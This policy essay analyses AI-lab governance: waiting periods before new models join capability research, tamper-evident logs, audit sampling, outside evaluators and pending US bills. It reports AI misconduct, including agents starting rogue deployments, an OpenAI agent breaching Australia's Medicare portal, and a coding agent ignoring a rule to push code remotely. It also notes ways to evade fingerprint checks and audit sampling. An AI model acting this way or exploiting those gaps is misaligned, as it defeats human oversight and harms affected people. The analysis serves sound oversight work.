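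Delaying a public release does not by itself limit how a developer uses a model internally. Tech Trenches, a critical blog by a software engineer, reports that Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of its lead as a result. But Mythos Preview had been available inside the company since February 24. The delay cost Anthropic sales and protected the public, but it did not prevent the company from using the model in its own AI development.

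### How much time a waiting period adds

Suppose one development cycle takes T days with only the old model, and the new model does the same work r times as fast. Without a waiting period, the cycle takes T/r days.

With a wait of w days, where w is no more than T, the old model keeps working until the wait ends. It completes w days' worth of the work, and the new model does the remaining T − w in (T − w)/r days. The whole cycle takes

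w + (T − w)/r days.

Subtracting T/r gives the time that the wait adds:

added time = w(1 − 1/r).

The added time is always shorter than the wait because work continues with the old model during the wait. If T is 120 days and r is 1.5, the cycle takes 80 days without a wait. A 14-day wait adds about 5 days, a 60-day wait adds 20, and a 90-day wait adds 30.

| New model's speed (r) | Cycle with no wait | Added by 14 days | Added by 60 days | Added by 90 days |
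|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 days | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 | 80 days | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 40 days | 9.3 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 | 12 days | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The top row may be the most realistic for now. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast covers a year and several models, so the gain from any one model was probably well below twofold. At r = 1.5, Anthropic's rule would have to operate for nine cycles, or about two years, to add as much time as the single six-week delay to pretraining.

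The effect grows with r. At r = 3, a 60-day wait doubles the length of the cycle, while at r = 1.2 it adds only a tenth. This is useful in a safety rule because the wait slows research only slightly until AI starts to drive it, and much more after that.

The formula assumes that the new model would speed up every part of the cycle equally. If the cycle begins with a two-week training run that agents can't speed up, a 14-day wait adds nothing, and a developer could schedule its work so that the two overlap. The wait would add more than the formula predicts if researchers put off difficult work until they could use the new model. The value of r also has to describe the whole cycle, which speeds up much less than the tasks that agents do fastest.

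The formula also stops working when the old model can finish a cycle before the wait ends, which would soon happen in a very fast loop. Suppose r is 10 for every new model, each model takes the same amount of work to build, and the wait is 60 days. The first successor takes 66 days. By then the developer is allowed to use a model that can complete a cycle in 12 days, and could build five more generations with it during the first successor's 60-day wait.

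Real progress would probably hit other limits first, such as the supply of chips. But a waiting period only restricts which model does the research, so a law meant to keep people involved would also need to limit how many generations can be waiting at once. The simplest limit is one, which would stop a developer from training another frontier model until the last one's waiting period had ended.

### What starts the clock

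Both of Amodei's versions of the rule apply to a "model", but the fictional developer produces a new checkpoint every two weeks, so the rule's effect depends on whether each checkpoint counts as a new model.

If the waiting period runs separately for each checkpoint, a 14-day wait ends on the day the next checkpoint appears, so the research agents are always one checkpoint behind, or about 1.1 points on the capabilities index. With a 60-day wait, they are four or five checkpoints behind. This arrangement is predictable, but it also delays a checkpoint that only fixes a dangerous fault.

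If related checkpoints share one waiting period that starts with the first, the developer can register an early, weak checkpoint, wait out the period and then keep training it. If any further training restarts the shared period, a developer that trains continuously can never use its new models for research. Both rules depend on what counts as the same model, which is already a problem for rules tied to model versions.

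The phrases "advances the frontier" and "significantly greater" suggest another approach, exempting small improvements. Suppose agents may immediately use any checkpoint within 3 points of the best one that has finished its wait. A 14-day wait then never affects the fictional developer, because each new checkpoint appears just as its predecessor finishes the wait and is only 1.1 points better. A 60-day wait still has some effect, but agents can use checkpoints up to two steps ahead of the last one to finish, so they are about one month behind the newest checkpoint instead of two.

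Timing each checkpoint separately therefore seems best. If the developer wants an exemption for an urgent fix, an embedded evaluator could confirm that the fix leaves the checkpoint's other capabilities about the same.

The waiting period also needs a clearer starting point than the end of training, because training has no obvious end. A developer can use a checkpoint while continuing to train it, or call a model finished and then fine-tune it further. The period could start when a server first records a fingerprint of the checkpoint's weights. The credential issuer would then automatically refuse any research role to a model with that fingerprint until the period was over.

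### Separating safety research from capability research

Safety researchers have good reason to want the newest model immediately, because they need to study it and it may be the best tool for finding flaws in the monitors. A waiting period that doesn't exempt them would delay the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

But safety work and capability work overlap here, as they do when a company moves chips from one to the other. Training the long-running model to remember its instructions kept it aligned for longer, and would presumably also make it better at any long job, including AI research.

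Even a modest leak weakens the rule. If a share e of the capability research goes through the exemption, the added time falls to

(1 − e) × w(1 − 1/r).

With a 60-day wait and r = 1.5, letting a quarter of the research through cuts the delay from 20 days to 15.

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides for itself where this line falls, though Amodei's essay mentions that an evaluator could judge it. A better rule would depend less on a project's purpose and more on what the agent can change. During the wait, the new model could read code, attack the monitors and examine other models. It could not merge changes to the training code, generate training data for the next frontier model or start training runs that feed into it. The job scheduler and code server can enforce those limits without information about why a researcher wants the work done.

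Some real safety projects would break these limits, as OpenAI's memory training would have if a new model had done it. A researcher could ask someone outside the team for an exception, and the developer could record each exception and the chip-hours it used. If exempt work rose from 2% of the new model's use in one wait to 30% in the next, an evaluator would know to examine the exceptions.

### Objections

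Olle Häggström, who thinks AI companies should stop altogether, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by at most 84 days. He admits this estimate is generous, because it assumes no progress during the waits. With r = 1.5, the six waits would add only 28 days. Six waits of 60 days would add 120 days, and six of 90 days would add 180.

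Amodei claims less for the rule than Häggström's comparison implies. He calls it a small first step, and The Straits Times reports his view that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on the next generation. That is true, but a two-week delay does little to slow development. The rule may be more useful as practice for a longer delay, because if Anthropic can't keep a new model out of capability research for two weeks, it won't manage 90 days.

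Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, unconditionally. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. thezvi finds no explanation in the essay for that last belief. The two sides disagree mostly about how dangerous the technology is, and calculations about waiting periods can't resolve that disagreement.

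The complaint that nobody can check the rule is easier to address. According to Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of the jobs that used a new model. The blog also quotes Amodei's statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". There is some support for the training delay, since Anthropic's S-1 disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that something was moved. The 14-day rule has no such support, but Anthropic could provide some by giving an embedded evaluator each checkpoint's fingerprint on the day the 14 days begin.

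Other critics think the proposal goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's collection that it would let the leading companies write the rules and shut out competitors. He also objects to giving officials the power to halt AI development. Another reaction in the collection contrasts Amodei's call for government action with the continued progress of Google, which has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October. Amodei acknowledges that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he calls a six-week delay "very substantial" and wants a law that would apply to all of them.

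Freedom Bunker is sarcastic about the chance that China would adopt a speed limit too. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is usually six to 12 months at most, which allows a rough estimate of the effect on that lead. A developer whose 80-day cycle grows to 100 days loses a fifth of its pace, or about 73 days of progress in a year. If Chinese developers advanced at the old American pace, a six-month lead would last about nine years with a 14-day wait, about two and a half years with a 60-day wait, and just under two years with a 90-day wait.

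If r were 3, however, a 60-day wait would halve the pace and use up the six months in one year. The wait would therefore set America back most against China in the same conditions that make it most useful for safety. Amodei answers, with thezvi's support, that America has other ways to slow China, such as tighter controls on chips, and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Time spent on security also protects that lead, which would be of little use if someone stole the weights. These replies are convincing for a wait of 14 days and reasonable for 60 at today's pace. They are weaker for a long wait in a very fast loop, where an agreement with China would matter much more.

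### Opening internal models to outsiders

A different proposal, called internal model transparency, would reduce the reward for racing by requiring any company that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies.

Suppose one company has the best coding model and another has the best data on scientific research. At present, the first company can use its private model to speed up all its work and eventually overtake the second in science. If it had to share the model, the second company could use it too and would still have the better data. Building a superior research model would no longer give a private advantage, so companies would have less reason to spend heavily on one. Outsiders could also look for faults in the model that the developer had missed, and no company could easily pull far ahead in secret.

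Under the proposal, a regulator would only have to check that outsiders were getting the same model as the developer's own staff. It wouldn't have to decide which capabilities were dangerous or whether a project counted as safety research. Even this check could be hard, because a company might offer rivals a weakened version or charge an absurdly high price. Comparing the models' fingerprints would expose a substitution, but not a hidden limit on how long the model could work.

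The more serious problem is that sharing would probably speed up AI research at first, because companies that had fallen behind would get better tools. Companies would also still want strong coding models to sell to customers. Sharing also conflicts with a gate, which starts with a few users and low-risk work because nobody yet knows how the model behaves. Sharing would give the model to several companies at that stage. The rules could be combined if sharing began only after the gate's first stages and every company followed the same waiting period. Without a common waiting period, a rival could use the new model for capability research before the company that built it.

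Giving access to independent assessors, who don't build competing models, avoids most of these problems. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can see some checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether models tried to subvert safeguards during internal use.

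thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. It also does nothing to reduce the competitive advantage of a private model. For a gate, the timing matters most. The fictional developer would put eight or nine checkpoints into use during a four-month assessment, so a report at the end could judge how well the gate had worked but couldn't help decide whether to admit any of them.

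## Checking from outside that the controls hold

Anthropic has said it will keep each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days. If an engineer broke that rule, the evidence would probably be a few lines in the company's own job log. Quotas, permissions and gates also leave most of their evidence inside the company. To check any of these controls, an outsider needs access to the developer's records and some reason to believe that nobody has altered them.

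The rule also has to be precise enough to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks outside researchers should for now concentrate on producing evidence about these questions. Cotra's argument is a good objection to auditing a claim that a model is safe, but it has little force against auditing a claim that no research job used a particular checkpoint before a particular date.

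### The record behind each control

| Control | Record that would prove it | Who could alter the record | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute quota | Scheduler's job log | Engineers who run the scheduler | Compare the logged total with power meters |
| Gate on a large run | Signed approval with a time | The people who signed it | Compare that time with the run's first saved file |
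| Permission | Access rules and gateway log | Security team, or an agent that breaks into the access system | Send a forbidden request |
| Expiring credential | Issuer's list of tokens | Anyone with the issuer's signing key | Present an expired token |
| Waiting period | Checkpoint's fingerprint and the jobs that used it | Engineers who run the model servers | Look for the fingerprint in research jobs during the wait |
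| Capability trigger | Test results and the tools the model had | The team that ran the test | Repeat the test on the same weights |

Nearly everyone who could alter these records works for the developer, and some of them may want the research to go faster.

At the fictional developer, an evaluator could use checkpoint fingerprints to check that a waiting period was kept. When a server first loads a new checkpoint, the developer sends its fingerprint to the evaluator. After the wait, the evaluator gets a list of every job that used a model with that fingerprint and checks that none merged training code, produced training data or started a restricted run. An engineer could evade this check by changing a single weight, which changes the fingerprint. So the evaluator also needs a list of every large model the servers loaded, and the developer has to explain any fingerprint that doesn't belong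 to a known checkpoint.

Controls that software enforces are easier to check than written policies. If the credential issuer automatically refuses research roles to a checkpoint during its waiting period, an auditor can test the issuer directly and then look for ways around it. To check a rule that exists only in a memo, the auditor has to find out what every team did. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that ignored a rule in capital letters and twice sent code to a remote server, and concludes that only rules built into code can be relied on.

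### Making changes to a log visible

A developer can make its log tamper-evident, so that outsiders can detect later changes. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint(i) = H(fingerprint(i − 1), entry(i)),

where H is a one-way function like the one behind macaroons. Changing one old entry changes every fingerprint after it. Suppose the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every evening. If someone rewrites Monday's log on Thursday, the new log won't match the fingerprint that the outside body received on Monday. The fingerprint is only a few dozen characters long and doesn't reveal what the jobs were.

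A related method arranges the fingerprints in a tree, which lets the developer prove that one job was in the day's log without disclosing the others. For a day with 10,000 jobs, the proof needs only 14 fingerprints, because 1 must be doubled 14 times to exceed 10,000.

Neither method can detect an entry that was false from the start or a job that never reached the log. Both also fail if the developer sends the fingerprint late, because someone could edit the log before then.

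### How many jobs an auditor has to check

Nobody can read 10,000 job records a day with any care, but an auditor can check a random sample. If a share p of the jobs break a rule, the chance that a sample of n jobs contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If 1% of jobs break the rule, the auditor has to check 299. If 0.1% do, the number rises to 2,995.

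These sample sizes barely depend on the total number of jobs. The fictional developer runs 1.82 million jobs over 26 weeks, and the larger sample of 2,995 is less than 0.2% of them. If each check takes 15 minutes, six auditors can finish the larger sample in just over three weeks and the smaller one in about a day and a half.

Sampling is good at detecting routine violations but poor at finding a single serious breach. If only one of the 1.82 million jobs copied the weights to an outside server, the auditor would need to check 1.73 million of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Auditors should therefore check every job in the most dangerous categories and sample the rest. The fictional fleet can complete at most about 630 training jobs of 10^24 FLOP in 26 weeks. At two hours each, six people could examine them all in a little over five weeks.

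### Deliberate concealment

The formula assumes that a forbidden job is as likely to be sampled as any other, and that the auditor will recognise it. Someone hiding a breach will try to make both assumptions false.

If false descriptions fool the auditor half the time, the auditor has to double the sample, from 2,995 jobs to 5,990. If such descriptions always fool the auditor, or the forbidden jobs aren't in the log, no sample is large enough, and the auditor would honestly report that 2,995 random jobs were clean. A developer that can predict the sample can clean up those jobs beforehand. The auditor should therefore draw the sample only after receiving the day's fingerprint, using random numbers that the developer can't influence.

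Agents might also hide jobs from the company itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without the company's permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. A rogue deployment might never appear in the job log, so even an honest company could give its auditor an incomplete log.

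The auditor can look for jobs missing from the log by comparing it with the power meter, but in a fleet of 100,000 chips, the power used by a few hundred hidden ones is hard to distinguish from ordinary losses. Meters built into the chips would help more, but they are years away.

### Written risk reports

A log can show which jobs ran but not why the developer thought they were safe. Delaney and colleagues propose regular reports on internal use that would explain this, with a structure that satisfies California and New York law and the EU's Code of Practice. Each report would deal separately with models that misbehave and employees who misuse them. For both, it would assess whether they have the means to cause serious harm, a motive to do so, and an opportunity to do it undetected.

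Evidence on whether a model has the means to misbehave includes how many of the company's own programming tasks it can complete and how much of its reasoning people can read. Evidence on motive includes "honeypot" tests, in which a model seems to have an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. The report would also list odd incidents, with a deliberately low threshold for inclusion. Evidence on opportunity includes whether models can extend their own access, how much of their code the company merges without human review, and what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch.

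The developer would update the report within 14 days if a change increased any of these risks or a serious incident undermined the report's argument. A quarterly report would cover small changes that add up. The fictional developer adopts a new checkpoint every two weeks, so the 14-day update could arrive just as the checkpoint it describes goes out of use. The update would still be useful because the next checkpoint probably has similar access and similar faults.

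Delaney and colleagues also want each report to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and to explain anything it leaves out, so that readers can distinguish deliberate omissions from gaps in the assessment. Details of defences against employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since publishing them would help a dishonest employee.

The company still writes the report, but an auditor can test many of its numbers. Suppose the fictional developer reports that people reviewed 40% of the changes its agents merged. If that is accurate, the share reviewed in a random sample of 400 merges should fall within about five percentage points of 40% in 95% of such samples. An argument that a model has no motive to cause harm is harder to test, and Delaney and colleagues expect such arguments to become the most important as models grow more capable. They concede that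 reporting alone is not enough and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess the reports.

### How long an incident can stay unreported

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on September 10. In those 84 days, the fictional developer would have put six new checkpoints into use.

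A reporting deadline can shorten only the second of these delays. California requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 26. But the incident probably doesn't meet the state's narrow definition, and the limit would not have shortened the first 54 days because the clock starts when the company discovers the problem.

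This gives developers an incentive to search their logs rarely, because they will then have little to report. A better rule would also require the developer to search records of outside network traffic within, say, a week, and to state in each incident report when the incident happened and when staff found it. Regulators could then compare how quickly developers notice problems. Regulators can't rely on victims to report incidents, because none of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed the intrusions themselves.

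### What employees know

An employee may know about jobs that never reached the log, so staff are one of the few protections against a company that hides things deliberately. Suppose 50 people know about a concealed project and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

If only five people know, it falls to about 10%. As agents take over more research, a developer may need fewer people to run a secret project, and this protection will weaken.

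Employees also have to believe that they can speak safely. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi takes no position on whether the firings were justified but worries that they will discourage others. All three researchers say that OpenAI's new agreements with outside assessors make it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

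The agreement with Apollo Research shows how this could happen. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumors, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence hardest to find in logs. METR, by contrast, has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

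### What evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators have gained much better access to Anthropic over the past year. When METR reviewed the company's pilot risk report in October 2025, the non-public evidence it had consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

Some later reviews drew on less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

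Anthropic provided METR with internal data over about 11 weeks for METR's longer study of how fast the company was developing its models. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced a further step, "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six team members have company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The terms of access vary a lot between evaluators.

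| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; no customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | Anthropic can't veto, but can require narrow redactions that METR may criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
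| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week study of the quality of alignment tests | No public results on models used only internally |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest here, and the ban on a veto is probably the most important of them. But the terms exclude model architecture, which could matter because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read. An evaluator who can't see the design may have to take the company's word that this isn't happening.

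OpenAI has also agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the survey METR proposed. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Most of METR's published work also addresses other questions. Its *Featured Research* lists reviews of risk reports, an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and a March 2026 exercise that attacked Anthropic's monitors to find weaknesses. This work is valuable, and the exercise tests one of the controls, but none of it requires checking whether a new checkpoint stayed out of research for 14 days. METR's current role at Anthropic covers the company's practices, so METR could check that if it chose to and had the right logs.

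### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

NDTV reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. SecureBio lacks that freedom because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

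METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. AP reports that it is funded by donations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, so it doesn't seem to need the companies' money. But it needs their permission to evaluate their models, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism if it expects to be invited back. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has closer commercial ties. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion.

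Evaluators could publish more of their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the developers they assess. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, says readers should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement. Readers still couldn't see what an evaluator chose not to investigate. A government could address that by assigning evaluators itself from an approved list.

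Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, argues that this arrangement produces useful evidence without fixing detailed rules too early. But a regulator can verify a claim only if it can see the underlying records, and the law currently gives the state no independent way to check a company's summary, as Kwon and Casper pointed out. The Carnegie report itself says the state must strengthen its system of evaluation and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

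### Secrets and redactions

An evaluator with good access learns things that competitors and spies would like to know. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses.

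Using the company's own computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, reduces this risk because the evidence can stay on the company's systems. It doesn't settle what can be published. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in METR's study but, according to ETV Bharat, accepts that they made the study harder for others to check. Cotra says secrecy also slows the spread of good practice, because competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents.

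Checks on specific rules may need fewer redactions than studies of why research is speeding up. An evaluator could report that none of 2,995 randomly selected jobs used a restricted checkpoint, without describing any of the jobs. Even the total number of jobs could stay secret, because the strength of the evidence hardly depends on it.

### Too few people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, to which Anthropic compares itself, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience, two auditors of a large system find real problems in the areas they reach, but their work gives no reliable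 assurance about the rest.

He is right that six people can't read everything, but they can check a random sample and draw conclusions about the whole log with a known chance of error. If they examined only whatever they had time for, they would learn little about the rest. A team of six could do the job checks described earlier in about two months of each half-year, leaving four months for questions they can't answer by sampling, such as whether a safety case is convincing.

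Ordinary security auditors can do some of this work, such as comparing timestamps, testing expired tokens and checking job records, which leaves the few people who understand frontier models free to study the models. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, which may be able to supply more staff than a nonprofit.

People with the rarer skills move between companies, evaluators and government. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A third writer works at Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge that regulators badly need, but they also make it hard to find an expert who has never worked for a company under review and doesn't hope to. A ban on evaluators holding shares in the company they review is easy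 to enforce, and it would be sensible to add a waiting period before they can take a job there.

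## Writing the controls into law

No American law yet requires a developer to limit its agents' compute or to keep a new model out of research on the next one. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and several members of Congress drafted bills to regulate frontier developers, and at least one of these bills could be used to impose such requirements. Anyone drafting such a law has to settle the same questions in roughly the same order, from which companies it covers to when it takes effect.

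*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan revised it in November, though Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Anthropic's draft is milder than these three. A fifth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals mainly with shutting systems down.

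### Which companies and models

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines frontier models by training compute and classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later training, as in California and New York. A "large" developer, counted together with its affiliates, has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It must write a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, also faces assessments by a licensed verification organisation.

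A company is covered only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so one that keeps its models to itself could be exempt. The fictional developer spends about $10.3 million a day on chips and researchers, or $11.3 billion in 36 months. If it earned only $4 billion in that time, the licensed verifiers would have no role. If it sold almost nothing, it wouldn't need the framework or the audit either. Anthropic's approach closes this gap by requiring a developer to meet only one of the tests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft applies to a developer of very large models if either its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

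The Kill Switch Act has a wider gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the act covers a system only if its training cost over $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would have no revenue from the previous year, so unless the final rules treat successive models as one system, the newest would be exempt when people know least about it.

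FRONTIER's July text also lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The regulator must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the threshold, yet those advances are a reason to lower it.

### What the developer must control

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. As described, it wouldn't require approval for a checkpoint that never leaves the company. SAFE goes further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

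FRONTIER falls between them. The July text requires a developer's framework to cover how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, and it omits the word "extensively", which makes the state laws ambiguous. It also treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover some break-ins that the state laws miss. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that Trahan's November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

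But FRONTIER's definition of a "substantial modification" fits the development loop poorly. The term means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so retraining an internal checkpoint or giving it new tools wouldn't obviously count. The regulator would write detailed criteria, but it couldn't use them to change the definition.

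### SAFE's limits on growth and inputs

SAFE's most important power concerns automated AI research. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and on the "inputs" that go into building frontier models. CAISI could also tell companies how much "meaningful human oversight" they must keep. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

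The draft's wording suggests that the company proposes the limits. If so, much depends on whether CAISI can reject one that is too loose.

A bound on growth is the more direct control, but developers learn how capable a model is only after training it. If the fictional developer, which gains 29 points a year on a capabilities index, had to keep its yearly gain under 15, it would reach the limit after 13 checkpoints, or six months. It would then have to shelve every better model until the new year. A limit of 4 points in any three-month period would spread the delay more evenly. Either version would need an index, and the dispute over METR's figures shows how hard it is to agree on one.

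Inputs are easier to count, because chip-hours and agent-hours appear in the scheduler's records. But if the next model does twice as much work per hour, a cap of 480,000 agent-hours a day allows twice as much research. CAISI would have to lower the cap with each new model or limit several inputs together.

A law that requires "meaningful human oversight" should also define it with numbers. If the fictional developer's 1,000 researchers each work 40 hours a week, an average of about 240 are working at any time. Each would be responsible for about 84 agents that together take 4,200 actions an hour, or more than one a second. The developer could call that oversight because every agent has a supervisor. A useful rule would list the decisions that people must make, such as approving changes to the graders, and require the company to plant bad changes and measure how many the reviewers catch.

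### Who sets the standard

Illinois has taken the simplest approach. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explains that the state's SB 315 adds third-party audits to the kind of transparency duties that California and New York impose. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety policies. If Anthropic put its 14-day waiting period in those policies, an auditor would have to check that the company observed it. But a developer could pass every year by keeping its policies weak, so ARI is still right to complain that no existing law requires safety practices to be adequate.

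Under FRONTIER, the regulator would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers. To pass, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the fictional developer expects $20 billion in benefits from its research agents, and a verifier estimates a 1% chance that they cause $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the agents pass. If the chance is 5%, the expected damage is $25 billion, and they fail. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 5%. The developer would also collect much of the benefit from internal use while outsiders bore much of the risk.

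Supporters see private verifiers as a way to keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, whose statement appears in Capitol Releases, opposes "freezing" rules in place and wants verifiers to compete and answer for real-world outcomes. But competition could also make verifiers lenient, since developers may prefer whoever is easiest to satisfy. To address this, the July text takes away a verifier's licence if it approves models that turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to document the faults they find.

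SAFE would have the government set the standards and do the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's legislative blueprint, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to do the tests.

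That capacity need not be enormous. Suppose five developers each put 26 checkpoints a year into use, and a team of six needs four weeks to assess one. The government would need

5 × 26 × 4 / 52 = 10 teams,

or 60 people. If it reviewed only every third checkpoint, as under an approval in advance for a range of changes, 20 would do. Finding 60 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them. IFP's public test sites for verification hardware would help such a team, as would access to government computers on which to repeat a company's tests.

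### Who can order a stop

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | The Commerce Secretary | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous, with emergency orders for a serious and immediate danger |
| MONITOR | The new regulator, by withholding approval | Before release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | When a model poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
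| Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting other agencies | After a covered incident |

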